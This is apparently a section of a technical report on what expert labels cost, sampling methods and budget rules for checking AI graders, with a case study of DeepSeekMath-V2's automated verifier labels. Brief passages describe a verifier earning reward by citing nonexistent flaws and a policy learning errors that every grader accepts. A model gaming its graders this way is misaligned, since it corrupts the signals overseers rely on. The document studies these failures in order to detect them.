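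When a team adopts a new grader, it should regrade saved outputs from the previous policy, so that it doesn't mistake a change in scores caused by the grader for a change in the policy. The new grader's errors may still differ between the two policies, so the comparison is more reliable if experts have labeled a sample of outputs from each.

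## What fresh expert labels cost and how the bill can be cut

A refresh becomes more expensive as the policy improves, because a better policy makes fewer of the mistakes that the experts need to find. Suppose a team wants to estimate a specificity of about 0.8 to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. Only wrong outputs count toward specificity, and the team needs

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

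of them. With random sampling, the experts also have to label many correct outputs. If 30% of the policy's outputs are wrong, they need to label about 820 outputs. If 5% are wrong, they need to label about 4,900.

The experts who labeled Hard2Verify spent about 2.5 hours on each solution. At that rate, the two samples would take about 2,050 and 12,300 hours. The larger total is roughly six years of full-time work for one person. These totals are only illustrative, since the 2.5 hours cover step-by-step labels and several rounds of review, and a single verdict on each solution might take much less time.

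Individual labels can also take longer as the policy improves. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes labeling proofs by hand as increasingly time-consuming as the problems get harder and the errors subtler. And if the grader's specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, estimating it with the same precision requires 384 wrong outputs instead of 246.

### Labeling effort in recent studies

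The time an expert needs depends mostly on the task. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), lawyers took about five minutes per judgment to score legal work or choose the better of two versions. Physicians working on *ProMedical* (2026) needed about half an hour to compare two answers and check them against detailed criteria. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals took over an hour per comparison to judge work products from their own occupations, such as spreadsheets and presentations. For Starace and colleagues, grading one attempt to replicate a machine-learning paper took tens of hours.

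Clinicians also wrote grading criteria for individual patient cases in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), and physicians labeled answers to medical questions in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026).

| Study | Experts | Items | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JudgmentBench* | 51 lawyers | 3,069 judgments on 2,274 outputs | 242 hours |
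| *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | 20 clinicians | 3,108 rubrics | 919 hours |
| *ProMedical* | 10 physicians | Pairs of answers | About 30 minutes per pair |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals in 44 occupations | 220 tasks, 9 comparisons per task and model | Over an hour per comparison |
| Starace and colleagues | Machine-learning experts | Replication attempts for 5 papers | Tens of hours per attempt |
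| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | 10 physicians | 19,000 answers | – |

The figures measure different kinds of work. The 919 hours cover writing criteria but not applying them to outputs. Similarly, the 39 legal experts behind *PLawBench* averaged three hours per item writing and checking questions and reference answers. The *JudgmentBench* total leaves out 56 records that ran longer than 30 minutes.

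GDPval's nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks add up to 1,980 per model, which would take about 2,000 hours if experts made each comparison separately. Experts could rank more than two pieces of work at once, so the real total may be lower. For each task, the nine comparisons cover only three outputs, each judged by three experts. The extra opinions make each label more reliable but don't add wrong outputs for measuring specificity.

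### Choosing which outputs to label

The targeted sampling described earlier, which focuses on outputs that two graders disagree about, can also reduce the number of labels needed. The reduction depends on how many of the first grader's mistakes the second one catches.

In this example, a policy is wrong 5% of the time, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.8. Of every 10,000 outputs, 500 are wrong, and the grader rejects 400 of those and accepts 100. A second grader then checks the outputs the first one accepted and rejects 5% of the correct ones and some of the wrong ones. The table shows how many labels the team needs to estimate the first grader's specificity to within 5 points, if it divides them among the groups in the best proportions. It also gives the hours, again at 2.5 per label.

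| Sampling method | Labels | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4,900 | 12,300 |
| Separate samples of accepted and rejected outputs | 4,400 | 11,000 |
| Also split by a second grader that catches 80 of the 100 false acceptances | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Also split by a second grader that catches 20 of them | 4,200 | 10,500 |

Splitting the outputs by the first grader's verdict saves few labels, because the 100 false acceptances are scattered among more than 9,000 accepted outputs. A second grader that catches 80 of them places those 80 in a group of about 530 outputs, of which roughly one in seven is wrong. Even then, more than half of the 2,000 labels go to outputs that both graders accept, because the other 20 errors are among them. A real team would save somewhat less, since it wouldn't know the best way to divide the labels in advance.

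In active testing, a team uses what it already knows about the grader's mistakes, including labels from earlier in the same round, to choose what experts should label next. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, apply this idea to estimating a policy's average quality. Their estimate starts with the grader's score for every output. When an expert also labels the output, they add

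(expert's label − grader's score) ÷ chance of choosing that output.

Suppose the grader gives an output a 1 and the expert gives it a 0. If the output had a 10% chance of selection, the correction is −10, because this output represents ten like it. The average over all outputs is then unbiased even if the grader is biased, provided that every output had some chance of selection.

The best probability of sending an output to experts is proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on it, up to a threshold error above which experts label every output. If the grader's probabilities are accurate, its expected squared error is g(1 − g), where g is the probability it gives that the output is correct. Outputs it rates at 50% should therefore go to experts about five times as often as those it rates at 99%.

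Angelopoulos and colleagues used this method to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena. For a typical error of 5 points, it needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone needed. On just the comparisons where the cheap grader was most or least certain, it needed about 50%. But the expensive rater was the majority vote of ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the saving may differ with human experts. The team also took its settings from comparisons of other models, which isn't possible for a new kind of task.

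They also tested the method on a set of answers with human labels. Combining the grader with human labels beat using human labels alone, but actively choosing which answers to label was only slightly better than choosing them at random. The grader's estimated uncertainty varied little from one answer to the next, so it gave little guidance about which answers people should check.

### Errors that every grader accepts

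Sampling by disagreement can't find bad outputs that every grader accepts. Suppose the team in the example labels only the outputs that at least one grader rejects, and assumes that the rest are correct. If the second grader catches 80 of the first grader's 100 false acceptances, the team will estimate the first grader's specificity as 400 ÷ 480, or 83%, close to the true 80%. If the second grader catches only 20, the estimate is 400 ÷ 420, or 95%. Labeling more outputs in the same way wouldn't correct this, and the team couldn't tell from those labels that the estimate was wrong.

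The team therefore has to label a random sample of the outputs that both graders accept. A sample of 500 would contain about five errors if the second grader catches 20 of the false acceptances, and about one if it catches 80. Either count is too small to measure specificity precisely, but finding five errors would show that the 95% figure was far too high.

Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. The nine judges on the panel mentioned earlier were all wrong on the same 5.1% of items, so a team that looked only at disagreements would never have examined those items. Training makes this worse if the policy learns to produce errors that all the graders accept.

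Active testing has a milder form of the same problem. If a grader is 99.9% sure that a wrong output is correct, the square-root formula makes that output only about one sixteenth as likely to be selected as an output rated at 50%. The estimate is still right on average, but it can change a lot depending on whether the sample includes a few such errors. Setting a minimum chance of selection for every output reduces this risk but requires some extra labels.

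Labeling projects also use disagreement to save experts' time. In the German study, nine physicians divided up 3,600 questions so that two of them labeled the answers to each one. A tenth physician labeled a question's answers only if the first two disagreed on at least one of them. Everyone also labeled another 200 questions, which brought the nine physicians' total to 9,000 sets of answers. The total would have been 34,200 if each of them had labeled all 3,800 questions. *ProMedical* also brings in a third physician only when there is a disagreement.

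If the first two physicians make the same mistake, no other physician reviews the question to catch it. To estimate how often this happens, one can take the 200 questions that all ten physicians labeled and count how often two agree with each other but not with the other eight.

### Dividing a budget between experts and a grader

A team estimating a policy's average quality can spend its budget on expert labels or on running the grader on more outputs. Let V be the variance of the expert labels, which is x(1 − x) if a fraction x of the outputs is correct. Let M be the average squared difference between the grader's scores and the experts' labels. If the scores and labels are all yes-or-no verdicts, M is the share of outputs on which the grader and experts disagree. Let c be the cost of one grader call divided by the cost of one expert label, and let p be the share of graded outputs that experts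 also label.

With a fixed budget, the number of outputs that the team can afford is proportional to 1 ÷ (p + c). The formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues then makes the squared error of the estimate proportional to

(p + c) · (V − M + M ÷ p).

A larger p makes the first factor bigger, because the team can afford fewer outputs. A smaller p makes the second factor bigger, because fewer expert labels are available to correct the grader. The product is smallest at

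p = √( c · M ÷ (V − M) ).

Under this square-root rule, if expert labels become four times as expensive relative to grader calls, the team should halve the share of outputs that experts label. If M is close to or greater than V, the formula no longer applies and experts should label every output.

Suppose a policy is right 80% of the time, the grader has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.83, and an expert label costs 1,000 times as much as a grader call. Then V is 0.16, M is 0.05, and experts should label about 2% of the outputs. For a standard error of 2 points, the team needs about 131 expert labels and 6,100 grader calls. With experts alone it would need 400 labels, so the grader cuts the cost by about two thirds.

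This saving can disappear as the policy improves. If the policy is right 95% of the time and the grader's specificity has fallen to 0.5, V is 0.0475 and M is 0.044. Under the rule, experts now label about 11% of the outputs, and the saving drops to 6%. Giving less weight to the grader's verdicts, as prediction-powered estimates do, could raise the saving to about a quarter, still far less than before.

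Some graders are too weak to save much from the start. The automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If we assume each side of a comparison is equally likely to win, V is 0.25 and M is 0.34, so under the rule experts would label every comparison. Converting the grader's verdicts into accurate probabilities would lower M to about 0.22, but the saving would still be at most about 10%, even if grader calls were free.

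Landesberg and Narayan also derive a square-root law for dividing a budget. With GPT-5 supplying the expensive labels for 5% of the outputs, their method ranked pairs of policies correctly 99% of the time at about one fourteenth of the usual cost. Much of the remaining uncertainty came from the small number of expensive labels, so more grader calls wouldn't have reduced that part.

These savings all apply to estimating how good a policy is. Estimating the grader's specificity is harder because it still requires enough wrong outputs. The table of sampling methods is a better guide to that cost.

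### Machine-made labels in DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, started with expert labels and later replaced them with labels from its own models. It was training a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, which required a verifier, a language model that grades proofs. The company had to keep improving the verifier as the model's proofs became harder to grade.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that called for proofs and had an existing DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise its solutions. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of these proofs across different types of problem. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0. The team trained the verifier to list a proof's problems and predict the expert's score, with a reward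 of

1 − |predicted score − expert's score|.

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaws it lists don't exist. The experts therefore also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a second grader, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. When the team added this judgment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in how accurately it predicted the experts' scores. The meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, so they aren't an independent check by people.

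The team then used the verifier's scores as rewards for the policy. As the policy improved, it wrote proofs whose flaws the verifier could miss on a single reading. These were useful for training the next verifier, but someone had to label them. At first, the team ran the verifier several times on each proof and had people review the problems it reported, which was quicker than searching for them from scratch. Later, it automated the review too:

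1. The verifier analyzes each proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm its findings.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid problem, the proof gets a 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

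In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues write that its labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks. They don't report how many proofs were checked, how often the labels matched the experts' judgments, or what share of machine-approved proofs the experts rejected.

Experts also graded the finished model's highest-scoring proofs for three competitions. They judged that it fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, they gave it full credit on four of six problems and partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it fully solved 11 of 12 problems and scored 118 out of 120. The team's experts also graded its proofs for 60 other olympiad-style problems.

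### What machine-made labels can miss

The results strongly support machine-made training labels. If the labels had been mostly wrong, the policy would probably not have produced so many proofs that experts accepted. Machine labeling also has an advantage on hard proofs, because extra analyses cost far less than extra expert hours. Checking a reported flaw is also easier than finding one, for both people and models.

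But repeated checks are much less effective if they share the same weakness. Suppose each analysis has a 10% chance of finding the flaw in a wrong proof, independently of the others. With 64 analyses, the number DeepSeek used in its final proof search, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%, so only about one in 1,000 wrong proofs would get a 1. But if 50 of those 1,000 proofs contain a kind of flaw that the verifier never detects, all 50 would get a 1, however many times the verifier checked them. The next verifier would then train on labels that mark these flawed proofs as correct.

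Shared weaknesses are plausible because the models are closely related. In each round, the team started the policy from the newly trained verifier, and from the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined both skills. Other studies have found that models are more likely to accept their own errors or those of closely related models. The meta-verifier can reject the verifier's false alarms, but it can't catch flaws the verifier misses because it checks only the problems the verifier reports.

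The experts' assessment of the final proofs is reassuring, but it covers only the proofs the system rated highest, on a few dozen competition problems. It doesn't show how often the procedure wrongly gave a 1 to ordinary training proofs. To find out, experts could check a random sample of proofs with that label. If they found no errors in 300, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. At 2.5 hours per proof, the check would take 750 hours, far less time than labeling every proof by hand.

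Machine-made labels are also a poor basis for a trusted set because the procedure discards proofs on which the verifier's analyses conflict. Those proofs are probably among the most useful for telling a good grader from a slightly better one. A team can still train a grader on the remaining labels and save its expert labels for testing it.

Earlier methods, including the reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues (2025), updated reward models without any new human labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) had the policy answer each prompt ten times and grouped answers with the same meaning. If one group was large enough, they paired an answer from it with one from outside it, treated the first as better, and retrained the reward model on these pairs. In human comparisons with a fixed reference model, the resulting policy won 57.4%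 of the time, compared with 55.1% for ordinary training. But if the policy usually makes the same mistake, this method rewards that mistake.

### When to refresh

Labeling a full new set for every version of a policy would be too expensive for most teams. Landesberg and Narayan suggest labeling a small sample for each new policy and recalibrating only if the old calibration fails on that sample. The same rule works for a trusted set. At each major policy change, experts label a small random sample of current outputs, and the team pays for a larger round only if the grader's error rates have moved. A new base model or a new training method counts as a major change. So does a long period of training against the grader, even if the policy's name and version number stay the same.

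Suppose the old estimate of the grader's specificity was 0.80, based on 246 wrong outputs. For the audit, experts label 200 random outputs from the new policy and find 40 wrong, of which the grader rejects 28. The new estimate is 0.70, about 1.3 standard errors below the old one, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The new estimate's 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.84, so specificity could also have fallen a long way.

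It is safer to decide before the audit what specificity the grader needs than to refresh only after a statistically significant drop, a rule that would leave the old figure in place here. If 0.50 is enough, the team can keep using the grader. If it needs at least 0.65, the audit is inconclusive and the team should run the larger round. At a specificity near 0.70, an estimate to within 5 points takes about 323 wrong outputs, or 1,600 labels when 20% of outputs are wrong, including the 200 from the audit. At 2.5 hours per label, the audit takes 500 hours and the rest of the round about 3,500, or fewer if the team can target the outputs where a second grader disagrees.

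A small audit works less well for a very good policy. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 200 contains about ten errors, and the estimate of the grader's specificity is uncertain by about plus or minus 25 points. The audit would detect a collapse in specificity but could easily miss a fall from 0.80 to 0.60. The team can pay for a larger audit or continue without knowing whether such a fall has happened. Continuing is riskier if the team is also training the policy against that grader.
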